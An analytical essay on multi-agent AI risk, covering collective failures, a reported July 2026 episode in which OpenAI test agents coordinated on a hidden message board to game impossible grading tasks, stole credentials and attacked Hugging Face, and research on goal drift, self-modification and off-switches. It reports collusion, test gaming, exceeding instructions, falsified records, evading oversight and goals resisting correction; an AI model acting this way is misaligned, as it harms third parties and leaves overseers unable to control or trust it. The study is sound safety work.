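List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of answers while meeting three conditions. The rule must accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give every member equal weight, and settle each proposition in the same way from the votes on that proposition alone. A group that wants to be consistent has to relax one of these conditions, for example by letting its answers to some questions decide others. A network's designers can choose which questions come first, so they can change what the whole network does without changing any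 of its parts.

The dilemma is a fairly mild warning about well-behaved parts. If P and Q are matters of fact, at least two of the three agents in the table have made a mistake, whatever the truth is, so reviewers who were always right would never produce the dilemma. But every real agent will be fallible, even if it means well.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Groups can also fail without voting. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Hammond and colleagues distinguish three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but fail to act together, as when two office programs keep using the worse of two file formats. In conflict, agents want different things and harm one another's interests, as competing fishing crews do when they overfish. In collusion, agents cooperate when people are relying on them not to.

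Collusion is hard to rule out by certifying agents one at a time, because the skills that help agents avoid miscoordination and conflict also help them collude. Pierucci and colleagues describe one way this can happen, which they call "agentic alignment drift". Each agent pursues its assigned goal and passes an audit when tested alone, but repeated dealings lead the agents into an arrangement that their designers never wanted. Agents may also signal to each other through ordinary-looking output, such as prices or the timing of offers, in ways that human overseers can't read.

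The simulated firms that divided a market between them fit this description, but they were well behaved only in a limited sense, because they pursued only profit. It is less clear that agents with scruples about undermining competition would also come to divide a market.

### Groups compared with their members

Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025). They had six language models reason about moral dilemmas alone and discuss them in pairs or threes. Some dilemmas involved directly harming one person to help several others, such as pushing a stranger in front of a runaway trolley to save five people. All six models rated such acts as more acceptable when reasoning in a group than when reasoning alone.

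Groups of people shift in the same direction, though apparently for a different reason. People in groups pay more attention to outcomes, while the models either gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial. Tests of single models alone would have underestimated how readily groups of models approved of harm. But the models were only rating imaginary acts, and a utilitarian would call the shift an improvement.

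In another experiment, groups developed a preference that their members had not shown. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, worked with groups of 24 to 200 agents. They repeatedly paired agents at random and had each choose a name from a shared list, rewarding them if their choices matched and penalising them if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and did not know it belonged to a larger group. Each group still settled on a single name. Some names won much more often than chance would predict, even when agents with no memory of earlier rounds showed no preference among the names.

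Such a bias can come from the way agents react to failure. Suppose that after a mismatch, an agent that chose A tries it again 60% of the time, while an agent that chose B tries it again 50% of the time. Their first choices show no bias, but over many rounds the difference can build up until every agent uses A. The bias was present in the individual agents from the start, and an inspector could have found it by testing how single agents respond to various histories. Inspecting the parts can therefore work if the tests cover how the parts react to one another, but the number of possible histories in a large network is enormous.

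### The message board of July 2026

A much larger group formed in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

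*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest independent account. Two of the researchers were from METR and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and worked with the messages and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards against hacking switched off for the test.

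The agents had a common aim because many of them had the same problem. In an estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's programs, the specified flaw can't be used to break in, and the instructions ruled out any other method. Agents with these impossible tasks looked for a general way to get a passing mark, which would help all of them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the marking worked.

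The agents also wrongly believed, from reading a paper on ExploitGym, that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deal with this check, which OpenAI never ran. Averaging over copies of one model doesn't remove a shared mistake like this.

### Division of labour

The board began on the evening of 8 July, when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The next morning, another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived, and the first agent sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research.

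The newcomer became a kind of manager. It reasoned that the agents could form a "broad coalition" but were duplicating too much work, and it sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed on parts of their work, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to the newcomer.

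Agents also worked out rules for sharing resources. They named owners for joint projects, asked others to hold off, and announced plans so that anyone could veto them. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate with a copy looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file. The owner later thanked it.

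The agents colluded against OpenAI, but they often coordinated poorly. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal and went ahead when it heard none. Others ignored requests to hold off, and one agent accidentally posted as another. After concerns about impersonation, at least 19 agents began to publish cryptographic keys and sign their messages, which is how the DeepMind plan would identify agents in a market. At least one agent seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

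Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. That seems likely, given how much work the agents did in parallel, but there was no matching set of isolated agents to compare them with.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

The strongest sign of a common purpose is that some agents put their own tasks at risk to get information for the others. Some experiments could crash an agent's run or make its task impossible to complete. Organisers sent recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little of their budget left. One volunteer got permission to go ahead on the condition that it accepted "permadeath". Another tried to postpone its experiment by two hours, but a recruiter reminded it of its promise and argued that the result would save hundreds of others. The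 volunteer then appears to have run the experiment.

An earlier volunteer had promised to report back after trying to force its system to restart, but its run ended right after the attempt. Over the next ten minutes, the others voiced growing concern, then declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

The volunteers may have sacrificed little. Several thought that a mistake had already disqualified them. If an agent values success at 100 but thinks its chance is only 2%, it gives up an expected value of 2 by volunteering, so even a slight concern for the others could be enough to make it volunteer. One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left, then decided that its own utility was "already near zero" and that a sacrifice was rational.

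Other agents helped when they had nothing to gain, for example by arranging for information to reach the board after their own runs had finished. But at least one agent did not let the group's aims replace its own task. It was the first to propose one of these risky experiments, yet it cancelled its own version shortly before submitting its work because it judged the danger to its result too great.

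### Why they joined, and who declined

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents analyse the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scoring program or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or other agents' records | 89 |
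| Obtaining infrastructure or credentials to share | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Taken at face value, they suggest most agents joined because the attack might help with their own tasks, and only about a fifth expressed a wish to help the group. Elsewhere in the records, though, agents often shared discoveries with no clear value for their own work, and few seemed to take from the board without contributing.

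More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it. Many recognised that it was outside their instructions, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One agent dismissed the concern with the thought "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators describe one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another refused to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

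The share of agents taking part had risen from about 20% once one of them found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Peer pressure may explain the rise, and the remark about peers supports that. But the breakthrough also made the attack more useful to each agent separately, so the rise doesn't show how much the agents were influenced by each other's example.

A refusal by one member often had little effect on the group. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to OpenAI, some agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, only for others to carry on in their place. When any member can act for the group, even very reliable members may not be enough. Suppose each of 700 agents would refuse a harmful step 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one takes the step is

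1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

If any member can instead block the step, the same arithmetic makes restraint more likely. Agents that each have only a 1% chance of objecting would together stop it 99.9% of the time. Something like this happened on a small scale when an agent found that it could email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board to approve or veto the idea. Another agent objected that the email would manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea.

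Copies of one model are unlikely to decide independently, so these figures are extremes. If all 700 agents always made the same choice, the chance of a harmful step would be 1%, the same as for a single agent. People would then be very well protected if the agents shared the right scruples, but having many agents would add no protection if they all had the same blind spot. Either way, the rule that connects the agents matters as much as the character of each one, as it did for the three reviewers.

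### How the activity ended

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs. Activity had already fallen a lot when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some of these noticed that their stolen credentials no longer worked. One decided to wait, and another told the board that it could not continue its line of work.

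The group shrank when its agents stopped running, but the conditions that produced it did not depend on any particular agent. On 6 July, while rebuilding the system that agents had been using to communicate, OpenAI had erased an earlier message board without recognising what the messages meant. By the end of 8 July, new agents had started two more, and the founder of the larger one didn't know about the other. Agents also invented personal mailboxes at least twice, apparently independently. This resembles Critch's agent-agnostic processes, which continue no matter who carries them out. Ending the runs stopped one group, but OpenAI would have to change the tasks, the training or the shared systems to prevent another.

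Some weeks earlier, a group of agents had formed on the public internet. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts, under more than 3,700 names, on an obscure German wiki. The agents had to answer timed research questions, often ones that other agents had already answered, and they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. When an administrator began deleting pages, one agent saved a backup copy where it would last longer. The researchers who found the posts think these agents were distinct from the group that attacked Hugging Face. The researchers could read only the posts, not the reasoning behind them. OpenAI later acknowledged the case.

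The July group is harder to dismiss as a freak result of impossible hacking tasks because agents in the wiki case also banded together, and they were mostly short of time. Both groups came from the same company's training and testing, though, so they are not independent evidence about AI agents in general.

### What the investigators could not establish

Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. Agents had deliberately falsified entries in roughly 7% of the records. All the examples found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

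Wijk and colleagues also had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise the records. These agents made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may therefore exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the group was, or be too charitable about its motives. This weakens the anecdotes about loyalty and sacrifice more than it weakens the message counts.

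The investigators could not run new tests on the research model, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published. The agreed scope excluded both how the behaviour arose during training and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems.

### Common purpose or trained behaviour

One reading is that the agents formed a common purpose. They called themselves a collective, divided up the work, covered for absent members and sometimes helped the rest at the expense of their own chances. According to Engadget, OpenAI's list of causes includes "agents adopting goals from one another". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (2026), describing three AI civilisations, each of which rose from the ruins of the last.

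On the other reading, the agents did what training had rewarded. In Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, an Associated Press story from September 2026, Vishal Misra, a computing professor at Columbia University, says the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and communicated because they had been rewarded for it. He also calls the security around them extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, considers the attack an example of negligence, not of a super-capable AI going rogue. OpenAI describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI admits to 'wiki incident'*, the company also said the agents had not developed objectives of their own.

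Some evidence supports Misra's account of the training. Patel reports that in May OpenAI was training a model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a task seems impossible. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases. A model with both habits might behave much as these agents did if it faced a hopeless task and a board full of unfamiliar agents willing to help.

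But explaining where a goal came from doesn't show that there is no goal. A sheepdog's breeding and training explain why it herds ducks, but it is still trying to herd them. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written before the investigators published their findings, similarly argues that an individual model pursuing success in ways its makers didn't intend is a textbook case of misalignment. Guerrero-Saade's charge of negligence is also compatible with a common purpose, since people can be negligent in containing a system whatever its goals are. And "exactly" is too strong, because the agents were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and many of them knew that they were disobeying.

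The two readings differ more over whether the group had a goal that its members lacked. On the evidence so far, it probably didn't. Each agent was already trying to get a passing mark before it found the board, and the attack, the assignments and most of the sacrifices served that aim for at least one agent. The closest thing to a new goal was some agents' wish to make the collective more capable in general, which they expressed even when it didn't help with their own tasks. They may have brought that wish from training or picked it up from the board. No one applied the formal test for a collective agent.

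The incident is also a poor test of whether well-behaved parts can make a badly behaved whole, because many of the agents were already misbehaving. Agents typically found the board while looking for ways to cheat. The group clearly extended the reach of each agent's discoveries, since hundreds of others could use them within hours.

OpenAI could learn more by repeating the exercise in a sealed copy of the system, with tasks that agents can solve honestly, and letting only some of the agents communicate. If cheating were rare among the isolated agents and common among those that could talk, communication would be causing well-behaved agents to cheat. If cheating were equally common in both groups, training individual agents better would be the more promising remedy.

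## Whether goals survive self-modification

Training individual agents better would help only as long as the effects lasted, and a network that rewrites itself could undo them. There are theoretical reasons to expect such a network to protect its goals, but also reasons to doubt that it could be sure of keeping them. In experiments, agents that learn from their own work have often lost some of the restraint their developers trained into them.

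### Judging a new goal by the old one

Omohundro argued that almost any system would have a reason to avoid being switched off and, similarly, a reason to keep its goals. An agent deciding whether to change its goal has to judge the change by its present goal, because it has no other standard. Suppose a network manages a river and its only goal is clean water. If it rewrote itself to promote shipping instead, a river full of barges would satisfy its new goal. But the present network makes the decision, and it refuses because it expects the change to lead to dirtier water. A parent reasons the same way when she turns down a drug that would make her happy to neglect her children.

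Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an idealised agent will never change its utility function if it scores every possible future by its present utility function and modifies itself only when doing so raises the score. Hibbard noted that Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, had reached the same conclusion about a hypothetical program called a Gödel machine. The program may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful by its present standard.

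### Three kinds of agent

The argument doesn't apply to every agent that can change itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, showed that it depends on how an agent evaluates the future. They imagined agents that can change their goals, or their rules for choosing actions, at any moment, and they compared three kinds:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the goal it will have at that moment.
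- An ignorant agent scores the future by its present goal, but predicts that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A realistic agent also scores the future by its present goal, and correctly predicts that a modified version of itself would act differently.

Their example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug lets it type a command that resets its utility function to give every situation the highest possible score, 1. Suppose good play earns an average of 0.6 a step under the original utility function. After the reset, the program would have no reason to play well and would earn only 0.1 a step by that original measure. If each step counts for γ = 0.9 times as much as the one before, a steady score of s a step adds up to s/(1 − γ), or 10s.

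| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of resetting it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Resets it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues proved that this pattern is general. A hedonistic agent can always get the highest possible value by making itself easy to please. It might care only about surviving to keep receiving high scores, or be indifferent to being switched off. An ignorant agent has no reason to change itself and no reason to avoid it, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with the best policy for its original goal, every policy it later adopts will also be the best for that goal in the situations it actually reaches. It can still change itself in other ways, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

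The proof covers deliberate changes by an agent that knows what each change will do. It doesn't cover goals that shift as a side effect of learning, or changes that somebody else makes. A realistic chess program might also tamper with the board to make it report false wins, since that would leave the program's utility function unchanged. For the proof to apply to a network, the network as a whole must also be the agent that judges each change. If each part protects only its own goal, the goal that their joint behaviour serves is left unprotected.

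### Why a proof of safety is hard to get

A realistic agent would want its successors to share its goal, but it also has to know that they will. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found a difficulty for agents that rely on proof. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor with the same essential properties, which then builds another, like identical tiles covering a floor. According to LessWrong's *Tiling Agents*, such an agent trusts its successors if it can formally prove that their conclusions will be true.

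Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that an action is safe. It wants to build a cleverer successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't foresee everything a cleverer system will do, so it has to approve the rule as a whole. For every possible action, it needs to prove from T that

if T proves the action is safe, then the action is safe.

Anyone who trusts T will find this obvious. But by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. The proof starts from a sentence that refers to itself, which is possible in any T that includes basic arithmetic:

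1. Let S be a sentence equivalent to "if T proves S, then P".
2. If T proves S, it can also prove that it does so, and putting these together gives a proof of P. T can check this reasoning, so T proves "if T proves S, then T proves P".
3. Now assume that T proves "if T proves P, then P". Combined with step 2, this gives "if T proves S, then P", which is equivalent to S. So T proves S.
4. Since T proves S, it can prove that it does so, and P follows.

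An agent that could prove the rule trustworthy for every action could also prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. If T proves only true statements, it can't prove either claim.

An agent could avoid the obstacle by using stronger axioms than its successor, including an assumption that the successor's axioms are sound. But the successor would then have to build a system with even weaker axioms. A network that started with 100 levels of axiom strength and rewrote itself every week would run out in less than two years.

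A successor can be safe even if the agent that builds it cannot prove so, as when a safe agent makes an exact copy of itself. Engineers approve software without proving that their own reasoning is sound, and an AI system could likewise settle for strong evidence. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong had not shown that such agents would tile, but the paper sketches basic conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would do so. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. This is progress on the logical problem, but an agent that accepts less than certainty takes a small risk with each revision.

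### How small risks add up

If each revision keeps the goal with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that the goal survives n revisions is

qⁿ.

If each revision independently has a 99% chance of preserving a goal, the goal has about a 37% chance of surviving 100 revisions. If the chance per revision is 99.9%, the goal has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 revisions and a 37% chance of surviving 1,000. For a 90% chance of surviving a million revisions, the risk of losing the goal could be no more than about one in 9.5 million per revision. Testing alone could hardly establish a risk that low, since it would take many millions of trials.

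One problem with assuming independence is that the same weakness may affect every revision. Suppose a single program checks all the revisions, and there is a 1% chance that it has a flaw that lets the goal change at the first revision. If it has no flaw, it never fails. The chance that the goal survives the first revision is then 99%, as before, but the chance that it survives 100 revisions is also 99%.

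One revision can also affect the next. A network that has started to care slightly less about honesty may check the next revision for honesty slightly less carefully, so q would fall over successive revisions. Goals can also change gradually. If each of 100 revisions moves a goal one unit in a random direction along a line, the goal will typically end up about 10 units from where it started, but it will end up 100 units away if competition or a flawed test always pushes it the same way.

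The formula also assumes that a lost goal never comes back. People who notice a bad revision may be able to reverse it, which could matter more than a small improvement in q. So the useful things to measure are how often revisions cause harm, whether those harms push goals in the same direction, and how well people can repair them.

### Agents that modify themselves

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured the harm from four kinds of self-modification: changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out and combines steps).

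To study the effect of changes to a model's weights, Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks the models themselves created. In one system, Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and then solves them. All the models that trained on their own data became less safe on standard tests, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. The researchers tested two models every ten steps over 200 steps of this training and found that safety declined gradually. Another agent, which learned to use a computer by practising what it had got wrong, stopped refusing harmful instructions and avoiding fraudulent websites.

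To study memory, researchers let a coding agent record strategies from three rounds of software repairs, without changing its weights. To study workflow, they had a program search for better ways to organise a model's work on coding problems. The best version made three attempts and chose among them. The researchers then tested both systems with requests for harmful code. They also tried telling the first system to treat its memories only as references, and the second to consider safety when choosing an answer.

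| | Before | After self-modification | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Although the new workflow looked harmless, the step that chose among three attempts favoured detailed answers, and the most detailed answer to a harmful request can be the most harmful. In one case, it chose a program that contacted an attacker's server over one that only printed a message. The workflow had been selected for better performance on ordinary problems but was worse on dangerous ones, which is a small example of the selection that worries Hendrycks.

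Harm could also appear suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent that remembered past cases behaved steadily for 50 rounds. It then gave a customer an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60, its safety had collapsed. An estimate of q based on the average of the first 50 rounds would have been badly misleading.

The results for tools differ because they don't compare an agent before and after self-modification. In 25 cases designed to invite security flaws, agents running on eight leading models made or used tools unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. When researchers offered agents useful code from the internet with hidden malicious parts, the best model refused only 7.3% of it. Telling that model to check for safety first raised the figure to 69%. This suggests carelessness more than a change of goals.

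The other results don't clearly show new goals either. An agent that stops refusing harmful requests may still be trying to do what its user asks, but with fewer restraints. The harm to victims could be much the same as if its goals had changed, and an agent with fewer restraints would also be more likely to resist shutdown.

### Learning from rewards and from others

In the experiments in *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), each agent's weights stayed fixed, and only the record of past decisions and rewards it could read changed. In one experiment, models could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, which deducted 0.2 from their reward, or by using a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A right answer earned 1.2 on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage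 points on a hard problem or about 42 on an easy one.

Han and colleagues trained versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a tool, then gave them up to five easy problems before testing them on hard ones. After five easy problems, one trained version's tool use on the hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The original model's accuracy fell less, from 54.8% to 50.3%, so the trained versions, which had started out more accurate, ended up less accurate. Accuracy fluctuated as the number of easy problems increased, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Using a tool less after easy problems is a bad habit rather than a new goal, but five examples were enough to outweigh the training.

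Another experiment let eight agents see what the others had done. Each could collude or stay out, and collusion succeeded if enough agents joined. Success multiplied a colluder's capital by 1.2 and failure multiplied it by 0.8, while staying out left capital unchanged, so colluding increased capital on average if the chance of success was above one half. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion at first lowered the collusion rate from 76.8% to 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the method. Collusion then grew over three rounds. In one run, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to eight, and agents that had been cautious in the first round cited that round's result when they switched to colluding.

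When collusion needed six or eight agents, early failures discouraged it, and it often fell to almost nothing. Experience can therefore strengthen good behaviour as well as weaken it, depending on what the environment rewards. The effects of training sometimes lasted too. In a bargaining game, some agents had to push a number up and others down. Agents that Han and colleagues had trained for these roles kept to them through all six rounds, while untrained agents increasingly strayed from theirs. These results fit the idea behind the governance graph, that people can influence agents through the rules they work under, but they also mean that bad rules could undo good training.

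### Goals inherited from a predecessor

Agents may drift from a goal even without rewards. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents kept to the goal in their instructions over a long task, while messages pushed them towards another goal. All the agents drifted to some extent. This seemed to be partly because they increasingly copied patterns in the record of the task as it grew longer.

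Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. An agent managed a simulated fund and had to maximise profit, while news and messages urged it to cut emissions. The researchers measured drift as

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − M)/B,

where G is the money invested in line with the goal, M is the money invested against it, and B is the total. An agent with 80 of its 100 dollars in the right shares and 20 in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2.

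Over 30 steps, the newer models showed almost no drift, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had been running and showed them its record. Several now drifted too, although they still had instructions to maximise profit. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally made the drift worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched on typically recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the fund settings tested.

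The models dated from 2025 and were each tested in only ten runs, so their ranking matters less than how the drift spread. When agents in a network hand over unfinished work, each receives a record to copy. The agents that attacked Hugging Face passed on notes this way. Replacing a faulty agent with a better one may not be enough to stop the drift if the replacement reads what the faulty one left behind.

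### A society of agents on its own

In the most pessimistic result, *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that a society of AI agents can't improve itself continuously, stay completely isolated from people and remain as safe as it was at the start, all at the same time. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) covers 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days.

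In their model, agents produce text, select some of it, and train on nothing else. Let π\* be the outputs that would best meet human safety standards and Θₜ the state of all the agents after t rounds. Isolation means that no new information about π\* enters after the start, so

I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ),

where the mutual information I measures how much the agents' state reveals about those standards.

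The mechanism is easiest to see with rare behaviour. Suppose one output in a thousand shows an agent refusing a certain unusual and dangerous request. If the next generation trains on 1,000 random outputs, there is a 37% chance that none of them is such a refusal. It would then have no examples of the behaviour to learn from, and may lose it.

The inequality allows the information to stay the same, as it would if every generation copied the last one perfectly, so it doesn't by itself prove that safety must decline. Agents could also keep a fixed written record of their original standards and consult it, which would preserve the information without human help. Wang and colleagues therefore have better support for their claim that nobody can assume safety will last than for their claim that its loss is inevitable.

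In the paper's observations of Moltbook, agents agreed on false claims, gave up their restraints over long conversations, and fell into repetitive loops. The paper also reports that safety declined in two closed systems of agents. But Moltbook is a poor example of isolation, since people set up the agents and can give them instructions. Reading posts also changes only the text an agent is working from, not its weights. The paper's argument depends on agents receiving no outside information, so it does not apply when people keep testing the network against their own standards.

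### How far AI now builds AI

AI models do a large and growing share of the work of designing and training their successors, though no AI company says its models do this unaided. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its software. In a regular test, Anthropic gives Claude a program that trains a small model and asks it to make the program run faster. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

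Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an alignment research question, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the strong model's results under weak supervision and its results when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, designing every experiment themselves. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

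OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives a more mixed picture. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from an estimated 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs, 35% of jobs launching them, and 25% of jobs writing the software that runs finished models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over, which would explain part of the improvement.

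People still decide what to aim for. In an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The company also said it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

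Infobae reports that researchers working on the early training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with all its main ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. But for both models, researchers working on later training and safety monitoring said that every idea they named came from a person. Developers shape a model's behaviour most during later training, so on this account people are still choosing what the next model should be like, even though AI helps to build it.

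Checking the work is getting harder. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces so much code. An automated reviewer, also Claude, now reads every proposed change before it is merged. In a test on old changes, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Anthropic's website. That is useful, but it brings back the problem of the single checker, because Claude also writes most of the code.

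Anthropic says that rare cases of misalignment in current models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. It thinks models might instead find better ways to align their successors, and it admits that people may be unable to tell which is happening. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the company's co-founder Jack Clark says that each version of Claude could in future build the next without people taking part. The drift arithmetic would then apply directly, with each new model counting as one revision.

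### Protecting a goal or leaving it open

A network that protects its goals will also protect any mistakes in them. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong goal and later try to correct it, the agent will resist. If they build it to learn its goal gradually from people, it may have reason to stop learning, because a later goal would be worse by its current standard. Without such protection, though, a network may lose good goals through careless changes, bad rewards or notes left by a predecessor.

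Copying the record of a task can make a model abandon its assigned goal or keep pursuing a goal after its instructions change, and current models already do both. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers told it to minimise emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently carried on making money, although Qwen3-235B had also picked up GPT-4o-mini's drift away from its goal.

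Keeping a goal isn't always good. Menon and colleagues simulated an emergency room in which the agent was told to put insured patients first. Messages from the administration and the deaths of critical patients put pressure on it to prioritize the sickest patients instead. The researchers counted an agent that switched as having drifted from its goal, though most people would prefer an agent that did so.

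The choice depends largely on whether people can repair a bad goal. Suppose that each revision has a 1% chance of spoiling a good goal, and that people have a 20% chance of restoring a bad one. In the long run, the network has a good goal

0.20/(0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

of the time, whatever it started with. A network that locked in its first goal perfectly would do better only if its designers had more than a 95% chance of getting that goal right. If the chance of repair fell to 1%, the figure would drop to 50%, and locking in would look much more attractive.

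If a network's goals are left open to change, it might acquire a bad goal and then start to protect it. The chance of repair would then fall towards zero. Designers could try to protect only the network's disposition to accept correction and leave its other goals open, but they would have to get that disposition right at the start. They would also have to specify whose corrections count, so that someone who broke into the network could not change its goals.

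## Whether a distributed system can be switched off

Even if designers made a network that accepted correction, people would still need a way to stop it, and they might not know about every machine running a copy. People could still stop a network that resisted shutdown if all its machines were in one building with one power supply.

### A machine that leaves its switch alone

Most of the theory about whether a machine would be willing to be switched off deals with one machine and one person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that wants whatever is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The machine can take an action without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

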